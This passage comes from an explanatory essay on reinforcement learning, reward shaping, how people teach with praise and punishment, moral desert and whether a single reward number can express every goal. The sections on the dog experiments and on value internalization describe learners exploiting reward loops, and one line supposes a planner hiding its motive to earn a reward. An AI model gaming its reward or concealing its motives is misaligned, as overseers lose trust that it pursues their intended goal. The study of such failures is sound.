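Suppose the dog's potential is minus the number of steps left, so it is −4 at the start and 0 in the house. The dog then earns 0.9 × (−3) + 4 = 1.3 for the first step home, and 1.2, 1.1 and 1 for the next three. It gets −0.6 for going back from the second tile to the first. With a discount factor of 0.9, the dog earns a total of 1.3 + 1.08 + 0.89 + 0.73 = 4 by walking home. It earns the same total by pacing between the first two tiles forever, since (1.3 − 0.9 × 0.6)/(1 − 0.81) = 4.

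The totals match because each tile's potential is added when the dog arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so only the potential of the starting tile remains. The extra rewards thus favour no route over another, and any reward for reaching the house determines which route is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling, may make a worse policy the best one unless the designer knows more about the environment.

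Shaping does not guarantee faster learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that its benefit depends on the learner's initial estimates, as Wiewiora's result would suggest, and that shifting the potential function can increase the benefit.

### Training virtual dogs

A teacher who thought of feedback as reward would have to avoid cycles of moves that give a net reward. In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues asked 39 people online to train 24 virtual dogs to reach the house by the path. Each dog made one move, and together the 24 trials covered every move the grid allows. After each move, the participant set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (1). The experimenters also asked what mixtures of feedback a dog would accept. For example, 25 of the 39 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings and two praises than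 nothing. These answers let the experimenters check for cycles using each participant's own idea of what dogs like.

Of the 39 teachers, 36 produced at least one positive cycle. On average, a dog would have received a total reward of 1.20 for completing the six-step loop. Fifteen teachers rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as expected if they were using feedback as a signal. Another 16 rewarded dogs for being on the path even when the dogs walked the wrong way, which neither theory had predicted. These teachers may have wanted to teach dogs to stay on the path first and the rest later. Eleven of the 16 mentioned the house when describing the goal, so most of them had understood the task.

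People normally use praise and scolding to communicate, while treats and shocks affect a dog directly. Mixing them on one scale might have encouraged people to communicate, so the experimenters repeated the study with 80 people. Half used only shocks, taps, rubs and treats, and 36 of those 40 produced a cycle. The other half used only words, from a harsh scolding to strong praise, and 35 of those 40 did.

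Trainers often start generously and cut back, which might remove the loops that earn a net reward by the end of training. In the second experiment, 37 people trained one dog for eight simulated days. The dog improved whatever feedback they gave, and on the last day it walked the six-step loop. Rewards for correct steps had fallen but were still well above zero, and the loop earned 0.67 on average. In a longer version, 41 people saw seven days of perfect behaviour before the loop, which then earned 0.19, too little to distinguish from zero. Ho and colleagues count this as evidence that the teachers were communicating, because they were still rewarding each correct step and could easily have prevented the loop from earning a net reward. This evidence is weaker than that from the first experiment. The decline in rewards fits either account, because teachers who think the dog has understood also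 have less to tell it.

The third experiment used programs that actually learned from the feedback. It had three versions with 180 people each, and each person taught one program for ten days. Four of the six programs maximised feedback, two with model-free learning and two by planning, while the other two treated it as evidence. Simulated teachers that rewarded only arrival and punished wrong moves could train all six programs in the time allowed.

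The human teachers got every kind of program to stay on the path, but only those that treated feedback as evidence reliably learned to enter the house. Among the others, planners usually learned less well than model-free learners because they were better at finding loops that earned reward. The teachers believed that their bonus depended on how the dog performed alone afterwards. Even so, they did not cut rewards more for the dogs that exploited them, and in one version they gave the planners slightly more. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet.

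### What the teachers' choices leave open

These experiments tested teachers, so they do not show how real dogs and children learn. Ho and colleagues argue that because people do manage to train both, dogs and children probably understand feedback as communication. But real pupils differ from the simulated ones in other ways. A dog may be tired, impatient or keen to get into the house, and any of these could make pacing for treats a poor choice even if the dog only wants to maximise reward. Owners also have years to notice that a dog is exploiting them, while the teachers in the experiments had ten short sessions.

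Communication also cannot replace reward entirely. In dog training, a treat can mean "correct" because dogs like treats. If the signs were arbitrary, teachers could just as easily use shocks for correct steps and treats for mistakes, but Ho and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone would.

Praise and friendly faces activate some of the same brain regions as food and money. This fits the simpler theory, that learners treat praise like any other reward. But the same kind of signal could also appear if learners first worked out what the teacher meant and then stored the conclusion as if it had come from direct experience.

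Feedback is an update signal both for a learner that maximises reward and for one that treats feedback as evidence of the teacher's goal. Neither would learn the task if the teacher stopped giving feedback or gave it at random, so that test does not show which kind a learner is. The reward-maximiser adds the number to a return, so the teacher's feedback defines its goal, including any loops of behaviour the feedback rewards by accident. The other learner uses the number to estimate a goal the teacher already has, much as in de Font-Reaulx's evidentialism.

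Some effects of praise on people are easier to explain in the second way. Ho and colleagues describe work by the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer, in which people responded well to praise and badly to criticism if they thought the teacher did not know their ability, and the reverse if they thought the teacher did. Praise from a teacher who knows a learner's ability may suggest that the teacher expected little. Even the evidence-based learner in the dog experiments could not reproduce this, because it infers only whether an action was correct, but it could if it also modelled the teacher's beliefs.

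### Punishment as a message

Punishment is harder for the communicative view to explain, because it hurts whether or not anyone understands it. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments on what people expect punishment to do. People expected harmless punishments that sent a clear message to work as well as harmful ones, and in some situations they preferred the harmless ones. They readily looked for the message in a punishment and expected offenders to learn more when that message was easier to work out.

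Mott and Solomon (2025) found something similar by separating the punishment from what the recipient believed about it. Some punishments target an action and others target the person. When a recipient mistook one kind for the other, people predicted the recipient's later behaviour from that mistaken belief rather than from the punishment itself.

People also learn different things from a punishment depending on who gives it. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, gave 358 people stories about imaginary societies in which an authority catches somebody doing something unfamiliar, such as "daxing". When the authority cared about justice, a harsh punishment convinced readers that daxing was wrong. It was much less convincing when the authority did not particularly care about justice. Readers who already knew that the act was harmless mostly concluded that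 the authority was biased. Readers were judging both how wrong the act was and what motivated the punisher, and the same punishment could change either judgment.

These three studies asked people to interpret or predict the effects of punishment, and their predictions may be too optimistic. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* suggests that people respond to disapproval at first because it usually warns of something worse, but learn to ignore it if nothing follows. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 237 public goods games, in which players decide how much to put into a shared pot. Players were quicker to learn to contribute less when it was easier to see that keeping the money paid best. On this account, the incentive does matter, because people eventually stop responding to disapproval without it.

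People also punish for reasons other than teaching. In the experiments in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, people gave up their own money to punish unfair partners who would never know they had been punished. They punished more often and more heavily when the partner would find out. So people punish partly to communicate and partly to give offenders what they deserve.

### Keeping a lesson after the teacher leaves

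The 2017 article gives the example of Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences, which he does not care for at first. After Allen graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing that way because he now finds it satisfying. If he had been working for praise, one would expect him to have gone back to his old style.

A learner that treats feedback as evidence avoids this difficulty, because getting no feedback does not change its beliefs. But the dog that starts out considering every policy equally likely learns only which way to go on each tile, so it would have to start again in a different garden. Allen, by contrast, can apply his preference to texts his mentor never saw.

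In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated a reward-maximising learner that moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles, looking for a green square. Each step forward reduces its reward by 0.045, and a caregiver gives it 0.4 when it reaches the square. Positions and obstacles change from one episode to the next. The caregiver leaves after 6,000 episodes.

An ordinary learner soon stops reaching the square. This is the correct response to its new rewards, since moving forward still costs something and nothing pays for it. The second learner also trains a neural network during the caregiver's presence to predict the caregiver's reward for each state and action. When the caregiver has gone, the network's predictions take the place of the missing reward:

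U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

U is the learner's total reward, Rₑ is the penalty for moving, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the network's prediction. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. After the caregiver left, this learner kept performing as well as one whose caregiver had stayed.

The experimenters trained learners on grids with one obstacle and then moved them to grids with five. Learners with the internal reward improved by practising alone on the new grids, and ended up performing better than learners that kept their old policy unchanged. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner explain that a policy has to produce a whole sequence of moves, while the internal reward only has to identify whether one move achieves the goal, which is easier to carry over to a new place.

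The internal reward must be accurate, however. When the network had been trained on only a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the learner reached the square less often because it had found loops that the faulty network rewarded. These loops resemble the dogs' loops, but they came from the learner's poor copy of the caregiver's feedback, which itself contained no mistake.

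Each doubling of the rewards the network saw cut its error roughly tenfold, so a longer childhood produces a more accurate copy of the caregiver's rewards. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when the benefit of one more lesson is smaller than the burden it places on caregiver and learner. Their simulations show that internalising rewards in this way can preserve a lesson, but do not test whether children do it. The method resembles training language models on human ratings, with the caregiver in the role of the raters.

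In a final simulation, the caregiver rewarded the learner when another player reached the square. A boulder blocked that player's way, and only the learner could move it. With the internal reward, the learner kept helping after the caregiver left.

The caregiver in these simulations rewarded only the final result, but the dog experiments suggest that people do not usually teach this way. A parent would be more likely to praise the learner for moving the boulder, and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that their learner would then treat moving boulders as the goal. To learn to help, the learner would have to work out whether the parent approved of the action for its own sake or because of what it made possible for the other player.

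## Praise, blame and incentives in moral practice

In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulation, a caregiver gave the learner a reward of 0.4 whenever a player reached the green square. A father who thanks his daughter for moving a boulder out of her brother's way also gives her something she probably enjoys, but his thanks imply that she meant to be kind. He may be wrong, since she might only have wanted a toy behind the boulder. The simulated caregiver could not make this mistake, because its rule depended only on whether a player reached the square.

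### Deserving a reward

Much philosophical work on desert starts from Joel Feinberg's essay *Justice and Personal Desert* (1963). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* divides a typical claim of desert into a person, what she deserves and the feature that makes her deserve it, called the desert base. For example, a student deserves a high grade because she wrote a good paper. Feinberg held that the basic thing people deserve is always an attitude, such as approval or disapproval, and that a grade like the student's is a fitting way to express it.

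Usefulness cannot be a desert base, that is, a fact that makes someone deserve something. If punishing an innocent man would stop a riot, hardly anyone would say that he deserves punishment for that reason. Some philosophers explain this by saying that people can deserve things only for what they are responsible for. That rule seems too strict, because diners who fall ill from a restaurant's spoiled food deserve compensation and did nothing to cause their illness.

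Feinberg also distinguished desert from entitlement. In an essay on Feinberg's influence, Babcock gives the example of a race in which the fastest runner is injured. The runner who finishes first is entitled to the trophy, even if the injured runner deserved it more. Entitlement comes from a rule that ties a treatment to a feature, such as a trophy to finishing first, and a reward function is such a rule. MENACE was entitled to three beads for each win, including wins that came from an opponent's blunder. To ask whether the rule gave the right result, people need a notion of desert.

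The same payment can have different justifications. Feinberg thought garbage collectors deserve extra pay as compensation for unpleasant work. High incomes may also encourage people to develop useful skills, which he accepted as a reason for paying them, but not one based on desert. He called desert "essentially a nonutilitarian concept" and thought that deserving something is always a reason to be given it, though other reasons can outweigh it.

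### Resentment and training

In *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson (1962) asked whether blame would still make sense if determinism were true, meaning, roughly, that earlier events fix everything people do. Some philosophers had answered that it would, because blame and punishment regulate behaviour either way. Strawson replied that this effect "is not even the right sort of basis" for these practices as people understand them.

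Strawson began with ordinary resentment and gratitude. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. Similarly, you are grateful to someone who meant to benefit you, and much less so, if at all, to someone whose plans happened to benefit you. He called these feelings reactive attitudes, meaning responses to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show in their actions.

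Two kinds of excuse affect attitudes such as resentment and gratitude differently. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" show that an injury did not come from ill will, but others can still resent or thank the person who caused it for other things. "He's only a child" and "he's a hopeless schizophrenic", in Strawson's 1962 wording, suggest that resentment is the wrong response to him altogether. People then tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude and treat him as someone to manage, cure or train. Strawson held that people cannot quarrel with someone they view only in this way, though they may fight him. People can also take this attitude towards a normal adult for a while, for instance to escape the strain of a relationship.

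A trainer who uses rewards only to change behaviour takes what Strawson called the objective attitude. Praise and blame, by contrast, are demands on someone who can understand them and may come to make the same demands on himself. An offender who feels guilty may accept his punishment as deserved, unlike a rat avoiding a shock. Strawson treated young children as an intermediate case. Their parents partly train them and partly hold them responsible, and hold them more responsible as they grow up, so early scolding is something like a rehearsal for blame.

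Strawson thought that effects had some relevance, since he doubted that people would accept punishments they knew to be wholly useless. McGeer (2014) goes further and reads him as a consequentialist about holding people responsible. This reading is compatible with his objection to the optimists if the good effects depend on people blaming one another sincerely. For example, a parent who scolds only to get a result may be less effective once the child notices.

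### What praise conveys

Psychologists have studied blame much more than praise. *A Theory of Moral Praise* (Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro, 2020) argues that praise and blame, unlike positive and negative rewards, differ in more than sign. Blame depends more than praise does on whether a person caused an outcome, whether she intended it and how large it was. The paper proposes that blame serves mainly to punish and to signal the blamer's own character, while praise serves mainly to build relationships.

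Praise also gives information about what others expect. *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required* (Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro, 2024) reports six studies. Participants thought that people deserve more praise for going beyond their duty than for doing it. They generally expected praise to make a behaviour more likely. But when they learned that someone had been praised for a moral act, they inferred that the act was less common and less required, so they thought people would be less likely to do it. If a town thanks residents for taking their litter home, a newcomer might conclude that most people leave it. The studies measured beliefs about praise, and actual behaviour may differ, but a theory in which praise only strengthens the act it follows does not account for this inference.

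People also give less credit to someone who does good only to get a reward. In *Tainted Altruism* (2014), George Newman and Daylian Cain described a man who volunteers at a homeless shelter to win the affection of a woman who works there. Participants judged him less moral than a man who volunteered at a coffee shop for the same reason, although only the first had helped the homeless. Strawson's account of gratitude suggests this may be because the man's work benefits the people in the shelter but shows no goodwill towards them.

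### A fine for late parents

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with their children. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late parents. Then six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, just under $3 at the time, for each child still there at ten past four. The other four changed nothing. The six centres dropped the fine without explanation at the start of the seventeenth week, and the researchers kept counting until the end of the twentieth.

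Lateness rose over the first few weeks of the fine, settled at almost twice its earlier level, and stayed there after the fine ended. The four other centres showed no such change.

In a simple model, let b be what the extra time is worth to a parent and g the guilt she feels about being late, both measured in shekels. Before the fine, she comes late if b is greater than g. If her guilt falls to g′ when the fine begins, she comes late if b is greater than g′ + 10. More parents will be late only if guilt has typically fallen by more than 10 shekels. On this reading, parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they should not exploit, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy for less than the price of an hour's babysitting.

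The same model predicts that lateness should have risen again when the fine ended, because the service was free, but it did not. Perhaps few parents cared about 10 shekels either way, or some of the guilt returned.

Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that does not involve guilt. Parents may not have known what would happen to them if they were often late. Suppose a mother thought that each time she was late, there was a 2% chance that the centre would expel her child, which would cost her 1,000 shekels. She would expect each late arrival to cost her 20 shekels, until she learned from the fine that the actual penalty was 10. She maximises reward throughout and changes her behaviour only because she knows more about the rules. Data from ten centres in one city over twenty weeks are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

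### When payment reduces other motives

Economists call it *crowding out* when an incentive weakens the motives people already had. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined the results of 128 experiments on this effect. Typically, people worked on an interesting task, such as a puzzle, with or without a reward, and experimenters then measured how long they continued when left alone. Expecting a tangible reward reduced this time by about a third of a standard deviation. Praise increased it by about as much, though the increase appeared in college students and not reliably in children. Judy Cameron and colleagues, who had long disputed such conclusions, reported in 2001 that rewards increased people's interest in tasks they had found dull.

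Payment may also weaken moral motives. In a Swiss survey published in 1997, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site near their homes. About 51% said yes, but only 25% did when the question included compensation. The question was hypothetical, and the offer of payment might also have suggested that the site was dangerous.

Payment often works without crowding out other motives. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues offered some Swedes 200 kronor, about $24, to get vaccinated, which raised the vaccination rate by about 4 percentage points from 72%. A 2023 follow-up found no harm to later vaccination, trust or moral attitudes. Crowding out seems most likely when people already do something out of interest or courtesy and the payment changes what the act means to them, as it would with a favour but not with a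 vaccination.

In Deci's experiments, people whose reward was removed often ended up doing less than those who had never received one. Simple reinforcement theories do not predict this, because if a reward only adds to the value of an action, removing it should return behaviour to where it began. To explain the drop, a reinforcement theory would have to add that people learn something from the offer itself, much as Ho and colleagues' evidence-based dogs learned from treats.

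### Norms as products of reinforcement

People might nevertheless have acquired these practices through reward. According to Taha's summary of a 2023 conference session in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas suggested that the rewards people associate with right and wrong govern their sense of morality. For example, someone may take her litter home partly because others will approve. Moral judgements differ between societies, and attitudes to the environment or gender equality change over time, as one would expect if the rewards varied. But this evidence is weak, because moral judgements would also vary if people were reasoning from different beliefs.

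*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* proposes that approval and disapproval can teach people things that would be slow or deadly to learn from the natural consequences of their actions. A child who learns about poisonous mushrooms by eating them may die, and a farmer whose crop fails cannot easily tell whether the seed, the soil or the technique was the cause. A parent's scolding is safer and comes at once. Approval also brings lasting benefits, since a forager with few possessions depends on a good reputation.

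The proposal works only if the people who approve and disapprove are reliable, since learners would otherwise do badly by listening to them. It therefore relies on Kim Sterelny's argument that human ancestors hunted cooperatively as early as 1.8 million years ago. Everyone on a hunt could see who took too much meat and had a reason to object. Parents would then have wanted their children to learn to share, and the children would have benefited from learning to.

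Approval could become rewarding through ordinary learning, without a special instinct. Contented caregivers bring a baby food, warmth and gentle touch, while angry ones make loud noises. The baby learns these connections and comes to value approval for its own sake. This is plausible, but secondary rewards usually lose their effect when primary rewards stop following them, and the proposal does not explain why approval should keep its value for adults who no longer depend on their parents.

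Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, applies the distinction between model-free and model-based learning to moral judgement. Model-free values could explain why someone hesitates to push a stranger even when doing so would save several lives. Pushing people has led to bad outcomes in the past, and the low value learned from those outcomes does not change with the circumstances.

Together these accounts offer a good explanation of how norms spread and why breaking them feels bad. However, the proposal about cultural evolution defines a norm as a regularity in behaviour and does not explain how people come to think that a regularity is right. The way people learn a practice also does not determine what the practice is about. A teacher may use gold stars to teach that seven times eight is 56, but the answer would still be 56 if she had rewarded 54. Similarly, a child can learn through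 approval to ask whether somebody deserves approval, and then conclude that her own parents gave it unfairly.

### Sripada's argument against responsibility

Sripada draws a more radical conclusion from the same theory. In a talk on 2 May 2026 at the First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium at UMass Amherst, he argued that an agent built on reinforcement learning cannot truly deserve praise or blame. In his example, an agent's reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The agent might choose grapes by accident or because it does not know which path leads to cheese. But if it knows where the paths lead and makes no mistakes, it can only choose cheese.

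If the cheese is something bad and the grapes are something good, the agent cannot knowingly and competently do the good thing. It also cannot learn to prefer the good thing, because learning adjusts its values and policy to fit the reward function without changing that function. Sripada finds it intuitive that such an agent is not responsible for what it does. He presents this as a clearer version of older arguments about free will, one that does not depend on determinism.

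He rejects several replies. An agent in a larger world with more choices is just as tied to its reward function. An agent that acts randomly, taking the most rewarding action nine times out of ten and the other action once, will sometimes do good, but only in the way a faulty machine might. An agent that learns a new reward function is still guided in that learning by a higher-order reward function it did not choose.

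A more promising reply is to reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires. Such an agent might begin by thinking that deceiving others for its own benefit is permissible, ask whether it could will everyone to act on that principle, and give it up. Sripada answers that an agent rewarded for doing whatever its selfish interests require could follow the same reasoning and see that its principle fails the test, but this would give it no motive to change.

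The last reply is that agents with different reward functions might converge with enough experience, just as two people who start with different opinions about whether a coin is fair will agree after enough tosses. Sripada thinks this comparison is mistaken because opinions about the coin correspond to the agent's value estimates, which do change, while the reward function corresponds to the aim of having accurate opinions. Someone whose aim was to be wrong would move further from the truth with every toss.

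These answers show that experience alone will not make every agent good, but they do not establish that all such agents lack responsibility. The agent rewarded for doing what morality requires can recognise a bad principle and abandon it, even though a selfish agent cannot. Many philosophers hold that responsibility consists of this ability to respond to moral reasons.

The step from inability to lack of responsibility is also doubtful. Suppose a woman finds a wallet, and her reward function gives 10 for keeping the money and −5 for knowing that the owner will suffer. She keeps it, and on Sripada's account she could not knowingly have done otherwise. Yet none of P. F. Strawson's excuses applies to her, because she was not ignorant, nobody forced her, and she understands what the owner would say to her. She cares too little, which is what people resent. If the −5 were −15, she would return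 the wallet, and most owners would thank her without worrying that she was too considerate to steal. The philosopher Susan Wolf argues on similar grounds that blame requires the ability to do better, while praise does not require the ability to do worse. If Wolf is right, Sripada's argument might rule out blame for these agents but not praise.

Sripada says his argument doesn't need the premise, which he attributes to Galen Strawson, that people must be responsible for the preferences they act on. But his answer about learned reward functions likewise traces them back to a starting point the agent did not choose. Without that premise, it is unclear why the origin of the woman's reward function should matter.

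He leaves open whether people are agents of this kind, but applies the conclusion directly to artificial agents. That step also assumes that a trained system pursues its reward function. The policy-gradient robot does not represent reward, and after training it may do things that its reward function would score badly. Its behavior still depends on its training, so the worry about unchosen aims remains in a different form.

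P. F. Strawson thought that no theory could make people stop resenting and thanking one another, because human relationships depend on these reactions. His argument doesn't help decide how to treat machines, because people have no history of such relationships with them. Taha reports that Sutton and Haas disagreed about whether to recognise artificial agents as individuals.

### What a reward function can represent

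A day-care manager could put many of the reasons for blame into a reward function. It might give −10 to a parent who is late through carelessness and 0 to one who is late because they stopped to help at an accident. The state would have to include what the parent knew and intended. The formalism allows this, though both are hard to observe. The function could also give more reward for acts beyond duty than for acts that duty requires.

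A reward function cannot represent the possibility that the reward it assigns is undeserved. A designer can compare it with a second function that gives what each parent deserves, and correct any difference. But the learner is trained only on the original function, and the second may also be wrong. A parent unfairly fined for lateness can tell the manager that the clock was fast, and a reasonable manager will cancel the fine. The learner in a standard reinforcement learning problem has no such way to object.

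The number also doesn't show why it was given. A penalty of −10 may be a reproach or a price, and a learner that only maximises return responds identically to both. The parents in Haifa may have responded to this difference. A learner could infer the reason by modelling the person who set the penalty, but it would then be using information beyond the reward function.

The agent's motive is the hardest part to include in a reward. Suppose a designer withholds reward from anyone who acts only to obtain it. A planner that maximises its return always acts to obtain reward, so it could never earn this one honestly, though it might earn it by hiding its motive. The policy-gradient robot would qualify, but only because it does not know there is a reward. People often judge motives by what someone does after the reward stops, as when Allen went on writing clear sentences after his mentor had stopped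 reading them. A reward given at the time of the act cannot depend on that later evidence.

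## Whether a single number can express every goal

A parent's motive is hard to put into a reward function partly because nobody can observe it. Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. This implies that a designer who could observe everything that mattered to her could always find a reward function for her goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes simple goals that no reward function can express if reward depends only on the present state and action.

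"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" describes a designer, Alice, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she sets. Alice knows which policies are acceptable and needs a reward function that gives every acceptable policy a higher return than every unacceptable one. How quickly Bob learns does not matter here, so the reward only has to specify the goal.

### Two lamps

In a concrete version of their main example, Bob is a robot that alternates between a north hall and a south hall, whatever it does. On each visit it lights either a red lamp or a blue one. Alice wants the two halls to have different colours and does not mind which hall has which. Of Bob's four fixed policies, red–blue (red in the north, blue in the south) and blue–red are acceptable, and red–red and blue–blue are not.

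Let the discount rate be 0.9 and let Bob start in the north. The visits to the north hall then have a total weight of 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or 5.26, and the visits to the south hall have a total weight of 4.74. If N(red) is the reward for a red lamp in the north, and so on, the four returns are:

V(red–blue) = 5.26 N(red) + 4.74 S(blue)

V(blue–red) = 5.26 N(blue) + 4.74 S(red)

V(red–red) = 5.26 N(red) + 4.74 S(red)

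V(blue–blue) = 5.26 N(blue) + 4.74 S(blue)

Each of the four terms appears once in the first two lines and once in the last two, so

V(red–blue) + V(blue–red) = V(red–red) + V(blue–blue)

The two acceptable policies together earn exactly as much as the two unacceptable ones, so they cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones. For example, suppose Alice gives a reward of 1 for red in the north and 1 for blue in the south. Red–blue then earns 10, but blue–red earns 0, which is less than red–red (5.26) and blue–blue (4.74). A different discount rate changes how much the rewards in the north and south count, but the two totals remain equal.

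No reward function could express the goal even if Bob's choice of lamp affected which hall it visited next. Under any reward function, a policy that isn't optimal can be improved by changing its action in just one state. Changing one lamp in red–blue or blue–red produces two lamps of the same colour, which is unacceptable. So if one acceptable policy earns less than the other, some unacceptable policy earns at least as much as the worse of the two. If both are optimal, then both colours are optimal choices in each hall, and all four policies earn the same reward.

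A small change in the goal can remove the problem. If Alice objects only to two blue lamps, she can give a reward of 1 for every red lamp. The returns are then 10 for red–red, 5.26 and 4.74 for the mixed policies, and 0 for blue–blue. This works as long as she accepts unequal returns for policies she likes equally. If she requires equal returns for the three acceptable policies, the equation implies that blue–blue has the same return.

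Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of these sets had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets are not much like the tasks people choose, so this is weak evidence of how often designers will meet the problem. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function for a task in a finite environment or reports that none exists. Designers must know the environment to use it, and some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both.

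### Adding memory

Alice cannot express the lamp goal as a reward because the right colour in one hall depends on the colour in the other, and Bob's state does not include the other hall's colour. If the state includes the last lamp Bob lit, Alice can give a reward of 1 for every lamp that differs in colour from the one before. Red–blue and blue–red then both earn 9, and the other two policies earn 0.

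In principle, a designer could let reward depend on everything that has happened so far. But after 20 visits there are more than a million possible histories of red and blue lamps, and a learner would almost never meet the same one twice. A *reward machine* summarises the history in a fixed number of internal states, which change as events occur, and bases the reward on the current state. The lamps need a machine that remembers one colour. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) points out that ordinary reward machines cannot express tasks that require counting, such as lighting exactly as many red lamps as blue ones over a period of any length, and it proposes a more expressive kind that can.

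### Goals as preferences

Bowling and colleagues investigate exactly which goals a reward function can express when it depends only on the agent's latest experience. They define a goal as a preference over *histories*, which are sequences of what the agent observes and does. Because outcomes are uncertain, the preference must also rank lotteries over histories, such as an even chance of either of two histories. One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, it always produces the preferred lottery.

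This definition already excludes some preferences. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, Alice cares what Bob would do in a state Bob never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce the same histories, so Bowling and colleagues do not count a preference between them as a goal. People sometimes have such preferences, for instance when they value a friend's untested loyalty.

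The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: if A is at least as good as B, it remains so when each is mixed with the same chance of some third thing. Somebody who prefers an apple to a banana should prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate.
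- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference meets these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that assigns each history a number and ranks every lottery by its expected utility. The reward for an experience t that follows a history h can then be defined as the increase in utility, u(h then t) − u(h), and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. The four axioms are therefore enough to make the reward hypothesis true, provided that the reward for an experience can depend on everything that came before it. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

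### The fifth axiom

Their additional axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, removes this dependence. In terms of utilities, it holds that every experience t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting t first may therefore shrink or remove the difference between two futures, but can't reverse it. When γ(t) is 1, the axiom means it doesn't matter which future t delays. A coin toss between "t then A" and "B" is as good as one between "t then B" and "A", even if A is far better than B.

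Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and call the utility of t alone r(t). The equation becomes

u(t then A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A)

This is the rule for adding up a discounted return, except that the discount may vary from one experience to another. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference over lotteries has a reward function of this kind if and only if it satisfies all five axioms.

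The lamp goal violates the fifth condition. A blue lamp in the south is better than a red one after a red lamp in the north, but worse after a blue one. Because the color of the first lamp reverses the preference, no γ of 0 or more fits both cases.

### The agent's goals and the designer's

Bowling and colleagues first prove the theorem for the agent's own goals, which are preferences over what the agent observes and does. They then extend it to the goals of a designer, who sends the agent its reward and may see more than the agent does. The designer's preferences concern her own observations. If Alice can see both lamps at once and they stay lit, her latest observation shows whether the colours differ, and she can send Bob a 1 whenever they do. Her goal then satisfies the fifth axiom, although the same goal stated in terms of Bob's observations does not.

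Adding past results to the state also lets a reward function express some attitudes to risk. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses to take 0 or 1. The designer's score is the average total minus c times its variance. Always taking 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while taking the opposite of the first result always gives a total of 1. If c is above 2, the second policy scores higher, but the agent must remember the first result to follow it. If the state includes that result, the designer can write a reward function that favors this policy.

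Bob can still have trouble learning, because it sees only one hall at a time and cannot tell why the same blue lamp earns 1 in some weeks and 0 in others. If a learner keeps one estimate for each hall and colour, the value of a blue lamp in the south will depend on what the learner usually does in the north.

### Moral goals

The axioms can also be used to find out which moral views a reward function can express. Completeness is in doubt if some values, such as justice and mercy, cannot be compared. Bowling and colleagues mention this example, which comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. A judge might have no preference between a just sentence and a merciful one without thinking them equally good. If she did think them equal, any small improvement to the merciful sentence, such as a prison nearer the offender's family, would make it the better one. If she still has no preference after the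 improvement, she did not think them equal. No reward function can represent this, because two returns are either equal or one is higher. Chang argues that one thing can be greater than another only in some respect, such as length or mass, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* concludes that anyone who writes a reward function is denying that values can be incomparable. The judge still has to pass a sentence, but choosing mercy does not commit her to thinking it better, and she could choose justice in a similar case tomorrow without having changed her mind.

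Independence conflicts with a common idea of fairness. The economist Peter Diamond raised a problem of this kind in 1967. Suppose that a nurse has one dose of a drug and two equally ill patients, Ann and Ben. She thinks it equally good for either to have the dose, but better to draw lots than to hand it to one of them. Expected utility theory cannot represent this preference. If giving the dose to either patient has a utility of 1, a draw between them also has a utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.

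Psychologists and economists have long known that people's choices between gambles break independence. Bowling and colleagues reply that people don't always act in line with their goals, so irrational choices don't count against the hypothesis. This reply does not fit the nurse, who can explain why she prefers the draw and would stand by it on reflection.

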